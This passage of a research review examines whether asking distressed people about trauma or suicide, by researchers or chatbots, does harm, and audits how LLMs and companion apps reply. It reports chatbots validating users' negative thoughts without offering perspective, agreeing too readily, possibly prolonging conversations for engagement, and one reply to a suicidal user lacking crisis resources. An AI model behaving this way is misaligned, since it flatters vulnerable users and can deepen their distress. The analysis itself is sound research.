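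How people talk about problems also seems to matter more than how much they talk. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, asked 579 Finnish pupils which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with, and how they talked with each one. Pupils who named more classmates had slightly fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety (a standardised coefficient of −0.12), while those who dwelt on problems more with the classmates they named had more symptoms (0.22). Both groups felt closer to their friends. A second survey a few weeks later gave the same result for dwelling on problems, but the result for the number of classmates held only after adjusting for age and gender.

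These links are real but weak. Differences in co-rumination accounted for about 5% of the variation in symptoms. Unhappy pupils may also remember their conversations as gloomier than they were. Of the participants whom another pupil named as someone to discuss problems with, 37% did not name that pupil back.

### From one day to the next

When a study compares different people, some may just be more troubled than others. Kovács, Kocsel and colleagues (2025), in *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition*, partly avoided this problem by comparing people with themselves. They sent 178 Hungarian university students a short survey every evening for 10 days. On about a third of the evenings, students reported having discussed a problem with someone close to them. When they had co-ruminated more than usual, they had also spent more of the day dwelling on their feelings or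 worrying (a correlation of 0.39). This link was somewhat stronger on days when something bad had happened, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

A bad day can explain that pattern, although a stable trait like a gloomy personality can't. Kovács and colleagues say their study can't establish causation, since students reported the conversation and the worrying in the same survey. They cite a study of adolescents in which co-rumination predicted more rumination the following day, but not the reverse. They also cite one of the few experiments on the subject, in which couples who co-ruminated about a stressful issue outside their relationship had stronger physical stress responses than couples who talked about such an issue naturally. The experiment is better evidence of causation, but it measured a temporary physical response, not illness.

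Kovács and colleagues distinguish co-rumination from verbal rumination, in which someone keeps bringing up the same problem but the listener doesn't encourage it. By this definition, a user who describes the same break-up every night to a chatbot that only listens is ruminating verbally. If the chatbot keeps asking how the break-up felt and what else went wrong, the conversation is closer to co-rumination, although the chatbot has no problems of its own to share.

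A chatbot may not be able to avoid the problem just by asking no questions, because the evidence doesn't suggest that verbal rumination is harmless. Kovács and colleagues describe research in which people who ruminated verbally and got good support were more satisfied with the friendship than those who got poor support, but both groups were anxious and brooding afterwards. Perhaps they would have been anyway, since people who keep returning to the same problem are usually worried about it.

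### Feeling better without recovering

The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé has spent decades testing whether talking about an upsetting experience relieves the distress, as most people believe. People tell someone about 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences, usually soon afterwards and more than once. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reviews studies in which events that people had shared were no less upsetting to remember than events they had kept secret. When researchers asked people to talk about a past event, in some cases concentrating on their feelings, it didn't help them recover either. But those who had talked about an emotional event consistently rated the conversation as more beneficial than those who had talked about something trivial.

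Rimé argues that retelling an event without changing how one sees it just brings the emotion back. In his view, the listener's sympathy makes people feel closer and less alone, and they mistake this comfort for recovery. In *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects*, Zech, Rimé and Nils (2004) also point out that people keep sharing their emotions even though doing so revives them.

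A few experiments suggest that talking can help. In two studies from 1993 and 2000, people who talked about an upsetting film handled it better when they saw it again two days later than people who hadn't talked. A third study, from 2004, compared different kinds of listener. Only people whose listener challenged their view of the film recovered better than those who hadn't talked. Talking to a supportive listener or with no listener gave no clear advantage.

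Nils and Rimé tested the listener's role more fully. They recruited 89 people, each of whom came with a psychology student they knew well, usually a close friend. The participants watched nine and a half minutes of film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes. The researchers had secretly told some students to be warm and understanding and others to be emotionally neutral. They had also told half of each group to encourage a more positive view, for example by mentioning that the films had led to tougher laws and that people also do a great deal of good. Two days later, the participants watched the film again.

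| How the listener behaved | How upsetting the film was just after talking (1 to 10) | After seeing it again two days later | How helpful the talk seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Sympathy and a positive view | 6.50 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Positive view only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

Participants whose listener offered a positive view were less upset both immediately after the conversation and two days later. The standardized mean difference after two days was about 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.15 to 1.05, so the benefit could be slight or very large. Sympathy made people more upset immediately after the conversation, but this effect was gone two days later. Sympathy also made them feel closer to the listener and less lonely for a while.

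As with debriefing, people's ratings of the conversation didn't match how they fared. Those who got only sympathy thought it had helped them about as much as those who got only a positive view, although they were much more upset by the film two days later. (The overall effect of sympathy on these ratings was not quite significant, at p < 0.10.)

This is good evidence that the listener's response matters, but it doesn't show that sympathy does harm. The experiment didn't include a comparison group that stayed silent, and the extra distress was brief. Sympathy also didn't clearly cancel the benefit of the positive view, so a listener can offer both. It's unclear how much of that benefit came from reinterpreting the film, because the students also passed on good news that the participants may not have known, such as the closure of the livestock markets. There is no equivalent good news for most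 people who have been through a crash or a bereavement.

In 2020, Kross, Ayduk and others tested a similar idea in online chats, which are closer to how people use chatbots. People discussed an upsetting experience of their own. Those encouraged to see it from a broader perspective felt better afterwards than those encouraged to recount the emotional details. Researchers have since compared two response styles in a chatbot.

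Reappraisal may be less useful soon after an upsetting event. Nils and Rimé note that people at that point mostly want comfort and aren't ready to change their view of what happened. They suggest offering sympathy first and a new perspective later. That seems sensible, but their experiment didn't test it, because every conversation took place straight after the film.

### Letting off steam

The idea of getting feelings out of one's system has been tested hardest with anger. In 2002 the psychologist Brad Bushman had students insulted by another supposed participant. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had angered them, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a third group did nothing. Those who had thought about the person who angered them were angrier afterwards than either of the other groups. Unlike most of the rumination experiments, this one included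 a group that was left alone, so it shows a harm in the sense used here, though only a brief one.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman covered 154 studies with 10,189 people. Activities that lower arousal, such as slow breathing, meditation and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations (interval 0.43 to 0.82). Activities that raise arousal, such as hitting a bag or jogging, made almost no difference on average (a reduction of 0.02, with an interval from a 0.13 reduction to a 0.09 increase). So venting anger physically doesn't seem to reduce it, but on average it doesn't seem to do harm either. The meta-analysis mostly covered physical activities, so it's only indirect evidence about complaining to a friend or a chatbot.

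### What the listener does

Experiments suggest that offering a new perspective relieves distress better than sympathy alone, at least in the short term. The evidence that dwelling on a problem together is harmful is weaker because it is mostly correlational. Teenagers who co-ruminate tend to be more depressed and anxious, but their friends' questions may be a response to that distress as much as a cause of it.

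None of these studies isolates the effect of a question like the one the chatbot asked the woman about her crash. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, every listener asked which part of the film was most shocking and how the participant felt about its subjects, so the differences in results could come only from what else the listeners did. Co-rumination questionnaires mostly measure how long friends talk about a problem and how often they return to it, not who prompted whom. The laboratory task with its 45 prompts comes closest to testing repeated questions. It suggests that asking a user who is already low to keep examining her feelings could keep her low for the next few minutes, but would probably do little to the mood of a user who was fine.

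## Whether being asked about trauma or suicide does harm, 2000 to today

Trauma researchers have to ask people about the worst things that have happened to them, and an ethics committee usually has to approve the questions first. Many committees have worried that the questions would do harm. Since about 2000, researchers have tested directly whether they do, and the results are the strongest evidence that just asking about a painful experience isn't dangerous.

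Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo, in *How Concerned Are Institutional Review Boards About Trauma-Related Research?*, surveyed 123 trauma researchers, nearly all in the US. Sixty percent said a review board had raised concerns about questions on past trauma, and 14% said one had refused a study, although researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The most common concern was that the questions would "re-traumatize" people, leaving some suicidal or in need of treatment.

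Suicide research meets similar resistance. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* describes a survey in which 65% of ethics committee members feared that such research could increase the risk of suicide, partly by making people revisit their experiences. Some doctors have the same fear. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors in which 23% would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients for fear of encouraging suicidal thoughts. The worry has some basis, since suicides sometimes occur in clusters after press coverage of a suicide.

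### Questions about trauma

The simplest test is to ask people at the end of a study how they found taking part. In an early example, *Participation in Trauma Research*, Griffin, Resick and colleagues assessed 430 survivors of domestic violence, rape and physical assault. The vast majority tolerated the assessment very well.

*Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) pooled 70 samples with 73,959 adults. Questions about trauma caused some immediate but not extreme distress. People with PTSD or a history of trauma were more upset than others, particularly in interviews. Men and women reacted alike. Most people, including those with PTSD, found taking part a positive experience and did not regret it. In the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study* (2015), Jaffe described the average distress as low to moderate and the benefit as moderate to high. Participants may, for example,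 feel understood or glad to help other survivors.

Some people can be badly upset even when the average reaction is mild. According to *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals*, another meta-analysis found that about 25% of adults reported unexpected upset, unwanted thoughts or similar effects. The share ranged from 4% to 50% in the middle half of the studies, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to the effects of any particular set of questions.

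Part of the variation seems to come from how much people are asked to tell. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study of 100 women who had PTSD after violence and were about to start therapy. Their assessment took three to four hours a day for three days. The questionnaires distressed 8% of them, the clinical interview 19%, and talking about the trauma 53%. But there is no sign that talking about it harmed them. Nearly all (95%) were willing to do something similar again, and those who found the assessment more of a burden were more likely to complete their treatment.

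Researchers who measure distress only at the end also can't tell whether the questions caused it. So Murdoch, Kehle-Forbes and Partin (2017), in *Changes in affect after completing a mailed survey about trauma*, had 1,751 American veterans who had once applied for PTSD disability benefits rate their mood on the first and last pages of a long postal questionnaire. Depending on the group, 29% to 42% were sadder at the end and 13% to 23% were happier. The average change was at most 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. Veterans who seemed to have PTSD were often sadder before they started, so some of the extra distress that Jaffe and colleagues found in people with PTSD may not have come from the questions.

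Murdoch and colleagues had no comparison group, and spending half an hour or more on any questionnaire might lower people's mood. They cite a randomised trial in which veterans with PTSD either received a trauma survey by post or did not. In the eight weeks afterwards, both groups made fewer mental health visits than before, and the decrease was similar. This evidence is useful because it covers two months and doesn't depend on how people say they feel.

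Other experiments have compared trauma questions with neutral ones. *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, by Paing, O’Keefe and colleagues, describes one with 127 patients in treatment for PTSD and related conditions. The trauma questions left patients more upset, but by less than one point on a nine-point scale. *Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards* reports an experiment in which 504 undergraduates answered questions about trauma and sex or took cognitive tests. Those who answered the questions felt only slightly worse than those who took the tests.

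In their own experiment, Paing and colleagues randomly assigned 871 Australians and New Zealanders to answer either 40 questions about trauma symptoms or 40 about personality. They decided beforehand that a standardized mean difference (SMD) below 0.2 would be too small to matter. Average stress afterwards was 38.1 out of 100 in the trauma group and 37.3 in the personality group, an SMD of 0.03 (90% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.14). The whole interval is below 0.2, so the result is evidence that the effect is negligible, not just a failure to detect one.

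But the trauma questions did make people think about things they would rather not have (SMD 0.70). It seems a question can bring back unwelcome thoughts without causing much stress, at least in the first few minutes. The experiment is less informative about the woman with the crash, because the questions were about symptoms such as flashbacks, not what had happened, and most people finished in under four minutes.

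### Questions about suicide

Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers, published from 2001 to 2013, on whether asking about suicide makes people suicidal. None reported a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. Simon Wessely, one of the reviewers, had also worked on the Cochrane review that called for an end to compulsory debriefing. The two reviews are compatible, since debriefing involves much more than asking a question.

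Dazzi and colleagues also suggested that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. The evidence for this is weaker, because several of the papers tested some form of help, so their results don't show that the questions alone did any good. In one, people who had recently attempted suicide were less likely to try again if someone telephoned them a month later. In another, pupils reported fewer suicide attempts after an educational programme at school.

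A later meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018), pooled 13 articles and also found no significant harmful effect. Another, *What's the harm in asking?* (Polihronis and colleagues, 2022), pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. Polihronis and colleagues wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion.

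*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) reported a small benefit across 18 studies. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower. But The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* shows that suicidal thoughts fell only in studies that compared the same people before and after, and that studies with a control group, which covered 7,398 people, found no effect. Natural recovery could therefore explain the fall. It can't explain the difference in suicidal behaviour, which came from comparisons with control groups. However, Blades and colleagues included studies of information and discussion as well as questions, so that difference may not be due to questions alone.

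In one of the clearest trials, researchers randomly assigned 443 patients with signs of depression at four London general practices to answer six questions about suicide or six about health and lifestyle. About two weeks later, 28% of those asked about suicide felt that life was not worth living, compared with 24% of the others, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −5 to +13). These figures happen to match those in the made-up trial near the start, and here too the interval is too wide to rule out a serious harm. Adjusting for the patients' initial mental health shifted the estimate slightly in favour of asking (odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.66 to 1.18).

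Newer studies have tested whether repeated questions do harm. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) sent surveys to the phones of 82 adults in the Netherlands who had recently had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide (*Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*). National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study of 192 children. The table lists these with some of the other studies.

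| Who was asked about suicide | How often | Compared with | Followed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school pupils (2,342 in the trial) | Once | Pupils who were not asked | 2 days |
| London patients with signs of depression (443 in the trial) | Once | Patients asked about health and lifestyle | About 2 weeks |
| People with and without borderline personality disorder | Repeatedly for 14 days | People whose surveys left out suicide | 2 weeks |
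| 82 adults in the Netherlands | 4 times a day | Nobody | 3 weeks |
| 101 adults with recent suicidal thoughts | Up to 18 times a day | Their own days with fewer surveys | 6 weeks |
| 192 American children, mostly aged 8 to 12 | Weekly or monthly | Nobody | 1 year |
| Teenagers who had been psychiatric inpatients (54 finished) | Every 6 months | Nobody | Up to 2 years |

None of these studies found that asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts on average. But none of the studies longer than two weeks had a separate group that wasn't asked, and people who are suicidal when they join a study often improve anyway. Among children with no history of suicidal thoughts, the increase was close to statistical significance. Their odds of reporting such thoughts rose by 4% with each survey week (interval 1.00 to 1.09), although very few ever reported any.

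Some people say the questions made them worse. Of the 58 people who gave Kivelä and colleagues feedback, 22% said their mood had worsened and the same share said it had improved. Ten people (18%) said the surveys had triggered suicidal thoughts, and this was more common among those with PTSD. Yet their daily ratings of suicidal thoughts did not rise over the three weeks. It's hard to tell from ten people whether the effect was too brief for the surveys to detect or whether they blamed the surveys for thoughts they would have had anyway.

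In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (2026), Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues interviewed 16 people whom they had surveyed for about six months after a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Some said the surveys had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, but none said the surveys had led them to act. Some also doubted they would be able or willing to answer during a crisis. If people stop answering when they are at their worst, the surveys will miss the moments when a question is most likely to do harm.

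A person's state at the time may matter more than their history. *Reactivity to experience sampling among adolescents* (2025) reports that participants found surveys more disruptive when their thoughts of self-harm were more intense, but that a history of such thoughts made no difference.

None of this settles whether asking ever contributes to a suicide. In the letter *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, Hubbeling (2014) objected that the studies Dazzi and colleagues reviewed had measured suicidal thoughts, and in a few cases attempts, but not deaths. In a published reply, Dazzi and colleagues accepted this limitation and doubted that anyone would ever get definitive data, but argued that ethics committees should still have evidence for any restriction they impose. The London researchers calculated that they would have needed more than a million people to detect a difference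 in self-harm over two weeks. Dazzi and colleagues have the stronger argument, because not asking can also do harm by leaving a suicidal person unnoticed and without help.

### What the participants had agreed to

People in many of these studies knew beforehand what they would be asked about, although the London researchers had told patients only that they would ask about "health and emotional problems", without mentioning suicide. The veterans' cover letter described the questions, warned that some might be upsetting and told them to skip any they disliked, and the questionnaire had helpline numbers throughout. Kivelä and colleagues wrote a safety plan with each participant and informed their doctor. In *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, researchers checked that participants knew they could say "pass" or stop without a good reason. Only 3 of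 186 rated taking part negatively.

Nobody has shown how much these precautions matter, but they could explain some of the good results. *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research* suggests that students in Northern Ireland may have coped well with questions about sexual trauma because the recruitment advertisements had told them what to expect. Warnings also let people who expect to be upset stay away. Only 60% of the Gulf War veterans returned their questionnaire, and nobody knows how the rest would have reacted. Kivelä and colleagues excluded people with psychosis, bipolar disorder or severe drug or alcohol dependence.

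The woman in the crash example has had no warning of the chatbot's question. She can ignore it, but she needs the same chatbot for the email, so ignoring the question may feel less natural than leaving a box blank. The crash also happened last night, whereas the Gulf War veterans were asked about events more than 15 years earlier.

The bigger difference is that a chatbot can respond to an answer by asking for more detail, suggesting what the experience means and carrying on for an hour, while a questionnaire moves on to the next item whatever someone writes. Few of the studies involved anything like this. The closest are four interview studies that Dazzi and colleagues describe, in which 63 people with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts talked at length about that history. By the end, 57% felt better and 22% felt worse, mostly because the interview had reminded them of their difficulties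 or made them ashamed. Several of those who felt worse expected the feeling to pass, but the studies collected no ratings after the interviews ended.

So asking is usually safe, and if conversations about painful experiences do harm people, the harm more likely comes from what follows the answer. The Amsterdam debriefing trial is consistent with this, since its only sign of harm followed detailed work on feelings. But this is an inference, because none of these studies kept the question the same for everyone and varied the response.

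The evidence is strong enough to support a chatbot asking a user who sounds suicidal whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and it gives no reason to avoid asking the woman whether she is hurt. It offers much less support for asking her what she remembers most about the crash, because she would have to start recounting it to answer, and talking about the trauma was the part of the assessment that more than half of the women with PTSD found distressing.

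## What chatbots do when a user discloses distress, 1966 to 2026

The first chatbot, ELIZA, asked people to say more because it could do that without understanding what they typed. It searched each sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to that word (Weizenbaum, 1966). For example, a rule for sentences starting with "I am" turned "I am very unhappy these days" into a question about how long the user had been very unhappy. A mention of the user's mother could prompt a request to hear more about the family. When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed an all-purpose remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Near the end of the published sample conversation, the user typed only "Bullies", and ELIZA asked whether that had anything to do with a boyfriend mentioned at the start.

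Weizenbaum modelled ELIZA on a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, students and colleagues who tried ELIZA in Weizenbaum's office told it about problems in their lives and relationships. Many became attached to it, even after he explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

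These are one man's observations, but later experiments also found that people tell computers things they would keep from a person. In 1996 Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled 39 studies and found that people disclosed more when they answered questions on a computer, especially if the questions were sensitive. The difference was larger when the comparison was with face-to-face interviews, though it had shrunk over the years. In 2014 Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had an animated interviewer on a screen ask people about themselves. Participants who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person did. So a user may tell a chatbot about an assault or a death that they have told nobody else about, and its reply may be the only one they get.

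### The first reply

Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, examined current models' first replies to emotional disclosures. They used three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to write 54 messages about everyday difficulties, ranging from venting to practical requests with some emotional background, and gave each message to all three. Two clinically trained researchers, who didn't know which model had written which reply, sorted the contents of the 162 replies into categories.

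| What the reply contained | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Sympathy, reassurance or validation | 89.5% |
| Advice on handling feelings or relationships | 84.6% |
| An interpretation of the user's feelings | 67.3% |
| Practical help, such as drafting an email | 49.4% |
| A question or other invitation to explore the experience | 35.2% |
| A name for an emotion that the user had not mentioned | 32.1% |
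| Safety checks or crisis resources | 3.1% |

Almost all the replies expressed sympathy, but only about a third invited the user to explore the experience. Opus 4.7 did so in about two-thirds of its replies and Gemini in fewer than a tenth, which implies roughly a third for GPT-5.5. Gemini more often named emotions for the user. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each did that in about 20% of replies, so Gemini must have done it in more than half.

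The comparison with debriefing is therefore only partly right, because debriefers asked people what they had thought and felt, whereas these models more often offered an interpretation. Telling a user that she is angry because she feels abandoned is a form of processing, but it doesn't require her to recount anything. It also risks her believing a wrong interpretation. The 35.2% also includes harmless questions about the situation, so the share of replies that asked for painful detail was probably lower.

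*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined how GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models then checked the 8,930 usable replies for nine behaviours. The three comforting behaviours, such as calling the user's feelings understandable, each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies. Three that might change how the user saw the problem, such as offering another interpretation, appeared in 68% to 85%. The last three, which included agreeing with the user about what had caused the problem or who was in the wrong, appeared in 19% to 40%.

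These figures are fairly reassuring, because GPT-5.6 usually offered a new perspective, which is what helped people in Nils and Rimé's film experiment. In the role of a friend, the model agreed with the user 0.21 standard deviations more than it did by default and offered slightly fewer new perspectives. In the role of a therapist, it did the opposite. The model also agreed more with people who were venting than with people who wanted advice.

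Both studies covered only the first reply, so they can't show what happens after a user answers the chatbot's question. Neither study's messages were chosen to represent people who had just been through a trauma.

### Weeks of conversation

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied longer exchanges, totaling about 47,000 turns. Users of two companion apps donated 98 conversations with characters on Character.AI and 47 with Replika. The other 386 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that could remember earlier sessions.

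An AI model sorted the users' messages into five categories. Distress with an outside cause, such as a death or a difficult boss, made up 19% of messages, and distress from within, such as hopelessness or guilt, made up 5%. Another 7% were requests for help with a personal problem, and 2% expressed strong beliefs about the world. The remaining 67% showed no vulnerability. Each reply got one label for the main thing it did.

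| Main purpose of the reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 18.2% |
| Advice or other practical support | 15.2% |
| Validation of feelings | 10.6% |
| Expressing care or availability | 6.3% |
| Setting a boundary, disagreeing or referring the user elsewhere | 2.1% |
| Agreeing with a belief | 1.9% |
| Other, such as small talk and roleplay | 45.7% |

Outside the "other" category, which includes small talk, a third of the replies were mainly follow-up questions. The true share may be higher, because Chu and colleagues define follow-up questions as questions with or without sympathy first, but their instructions to the labelling model restricted the category to questions without emotional validation. A reply that said "that sounds frightening" and then asked for more may have been labelled as validation. More than half of the turns came from Replika, so the table reflects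 that app more than the other two.

When users expressed distress that came from within themselves, GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, and was 30 percentage points more likely to do so than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no most common type of response, probably because its users talk to many different characters.

The estimated probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a distressed user a follow-up question also fell each week, by 6.5 percentage points when the distress had an outside cause and by 8.3 points when it came from within. In a simpler count of the replies, only the decline for distress with an outside cause was statistically significant. Over the same weeks, the chatbot became more likely to set boundaries or refer users elsewhere when their distress came from within.

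Chu and colleagues regard the decline as a fault. They argue that follow-up questions keep people actively processing their problems instead of ruminating, and cite Nolen-Hoeksema's 1991 article on rumination. But Nolen-Hoeksema's experiments used prompts about people's feelings to make them ruminate. Whether a question interrupts or prolongs rumination surely depends on the question, yet "What could you try tomorrow?" and "What else did you feel?" would get the same label in this audit. A more innocent explanation for the decline is that a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions may have less left to ask.

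Replika and GPT-4.1 questioned users differently when they had high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. This is relevant because the most distressed people seemed to do worst in the debriefing trials. Replika asked these users more questions about distress from within (by 26 percentage points), and GPT-4.1 asked them fewer about distress with an outside cause (by 27 points). The groups were small, and Chu and colleagues treat both results as exploratory.

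### When the user may be suicidal

Clinicians who have coded replies to suicidal users consider it good practice to invite them to keep talking. In *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2025 on statements that would oblige an American therapist to assess the danger at once, such as threats of suicide or signs of abuse. They scored 30 replies from each model on five behaviours, from 0 (never present) to 1 (always present). For inviting the user to continue, Claude and Grok scored 0.83, while ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama scored 0.

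Whether a chatbot invites a user to say more is a poor measure of safety on its own, as one of Grok's replies shows. The user had written that they were going to "finally end the pain". Grok offered sympathy and asked, "What's been weighing on you the most?", but gave no crisis line and didn't ask whether the user was in danger. Claude, replying to the same message, gave several numbers to call before asking whether the user would be comfortable sharing more.

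*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's invitations to continue persist over several messages. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one risk factor at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. They coded 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. Only 14% of the replies invited the client to continue. Invitations became rarer as the risks accumulated, and by the seventh message the model was 16% as likely to include one as at the start.

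Judd and colleagues consider this withdrawal a hazard because someone who has just admitted to self-harm may feel rejected. Their concern seems right to me for suicidal users, and the research on asking about suicide gives little reason to fear that the conversation itself would harm them.

But neither team followed real users to see how they fared. Their definition also covers simple offers to talk more, which, unlike requests for details, leave the choice to the user.

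### From sympathy to co-rumination

Simulated conversations suggest that a chatbot's sympathy can also go wrong when it asks no questions. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) used an AI model to play distressed users in conversations with three small mental health chatbots. Each chatbot had given suitable crisis resources in at least 85% of single-message tests. In the longer conversations, the most common of the six kinds of failure was that the chatbot kept validating negative thoughts without offering a new perspective or suggesting a way to cope. In one example, by the twelfth message the simulated user sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot replies, "That exhaustion is valid."

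These simulations show that a chatbot can keep sympathising when it should change course. They aren't evidence that the chatbots caused the despair, because the simulated users could choose to escalate their distress or seek validation, and the software searched for conversations that went badly. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a similar problem in its worst simulated conversations and identifies co-rumination as the main driver. Psychologists who reviewed simulated counselling chats for the research in Brown University's *New study* (2025) also objected to excessive validation of users' beliefs. None of this work shows how often real users have such conversations.

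An invented six-message conversation, which continues the example of the woman in the crash, shows how the change can happen. In the first message, she asks for the email. In the second, the chatbot drafts it but also asks what she remembers most, which moves it from receiving her disclosure to eliciting more.

In the third message she describes the headlights and the noise, and says she keeps thinking she should have braked sooner. The chatbot replies that she must feel terribly guilty, a word she hadn't used, and asks what was going through her mind just before the impact. The question takes her further into the memory, so they are now processing the crash. The chatbot could still have changed direction by explaining that many people replay an accident for a while and that this usually fades. Giving people this kind of information did no apparent harm in the Amsterdam trial.

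In the fifth message she writes that she was thinking about work, that she never pays attention and that she ruins everything. The chatbot says it is painful to keep letting yourself down, and asks when else she has felt this way. She has moved from the crash to a general judgement of herself, and the chatbot accepts that judgement and asks for more examples. It also ignores her statement in the first message that the other driver hit her. One such reply isn't enough to count as co-rumination, but it is how co-rumination begins, and each further answer and question would bring the conversation closer to it.

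### Why chatbots might reply this way

Training on human ratings is a plausible cause of chatbots' warmth and agreeableness. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that this model scores highly. If raters prefer warm replies that agree with the user, the chatbot will become warmer and more agreeable, whether or not anyone intended it. Raters judge the replies without seeing how the user is doing a week later.

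Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to assess replies to other people's posts. By majority vote, they spotted only 60% of the cases in which two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply had endorsed the user's view or intensified the emotion. They also rated the friend's replies about as helpful as the therapist's (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Ratings like these would do little to keep a chatbot from agreeing too readily, but they don't show that raters reward excessive agreement.

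Ratings might also explain why the models interpreted feelings about twice as often as they invited users to explore them. Notsu and colleagues cite research in which users gave higher ratings to replies that interpreted their feelings, and became more certain of those interpretations. The link to training is still an inference, because companies rarely publish exactly what they reward in training. Santos and colleagues suggest that Claude's invitations to continue came from Anthropic training it on written principles. But Grok scored just as high on invitations, so training on written principles can't be the only way to produce them.

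Another possible reason chatbots still ask follow-up questions is that the questions keep people talking. IEEE Spectrum gives this as a reason for ELIZA's style, and a company that benefits from longer conversations has a motive to keep the questions. The evidence that they prolong conversations is weaker than one might expect. In the four-week study, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions, yet the conversations showed no clear trend in length. But the participants had agreed to talk to it every week, so they may have kept talking regardless of what it asked.

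A chatbot with long-term memory could bring up a painful subject after the user has stopped discussing it. Three weeks after the crash, the woman might ask for a route to her sister's house and be asked how she feels about driving. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) cites studies in which long-term memory encouraged people to keep disclosing, but that doesn't show that it revives old pain. Memory might even help by allowing follow-up, which single-session debriefing lacked. A chatbot that remembered the crash could notice a month later that she was still not sleeping and suggest that she see a doctor.

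Finally, a conversation with a chatbot has no natural end. A debriefing finished after an hour or a few hours, and a friend on the phone eventually has to go to bed. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes that chatbots' habits and users' biases can reinforce each other over time, particularly in vulnerable people, and a conversation without a stopping point would give that process more time. Half of the Replika conversations had no more than about 30 turns, but a few extremely long ones raised the average to 564. Much of the material was roleplay, so a long conversation doesn't necessarily mean that someone spent all that time going over their distress.

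## What happens to people who confide in chatbots, 2018 to 2026

Researchers can't tell from how kind or helpful a chatbot's reply looks whether it will slow someone's recovery, so they have to measure how people fare after receiving it. Several teams have run such experiments, mostly since 2025. People usually feel better after confiding in a chatbot, sometimes more so than after writing on their own, but most of the experiments ended within minutes of the conversation.

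### Reassurance or help with coping

*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for deciding how a chatbot should respond to distress. It compared two kinds of sympathetic reply, using results from 380 adults in Guangzhou, China, with an average age of 25. Participants first described a recent everyday event that had left them disappointed, frustrated, worried, misunderstood or excluded. Each then sent GPT-5.5 three messages and received a reply to each. On-screen instructions asked them to say what had upset them most, respond to the chatbot's interpretation, and say what they wanted to feel or do next.

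The chatbot acknowledged everyone's feelings. For half the participants, chosen at random, it also suggested another way of seeing the event, helped them choose one practical step, and stressed that they could handle the situation. It repeatedly reassured the other half, emphasised that it would always be there to listen, and encouraged them to come back for comfort.

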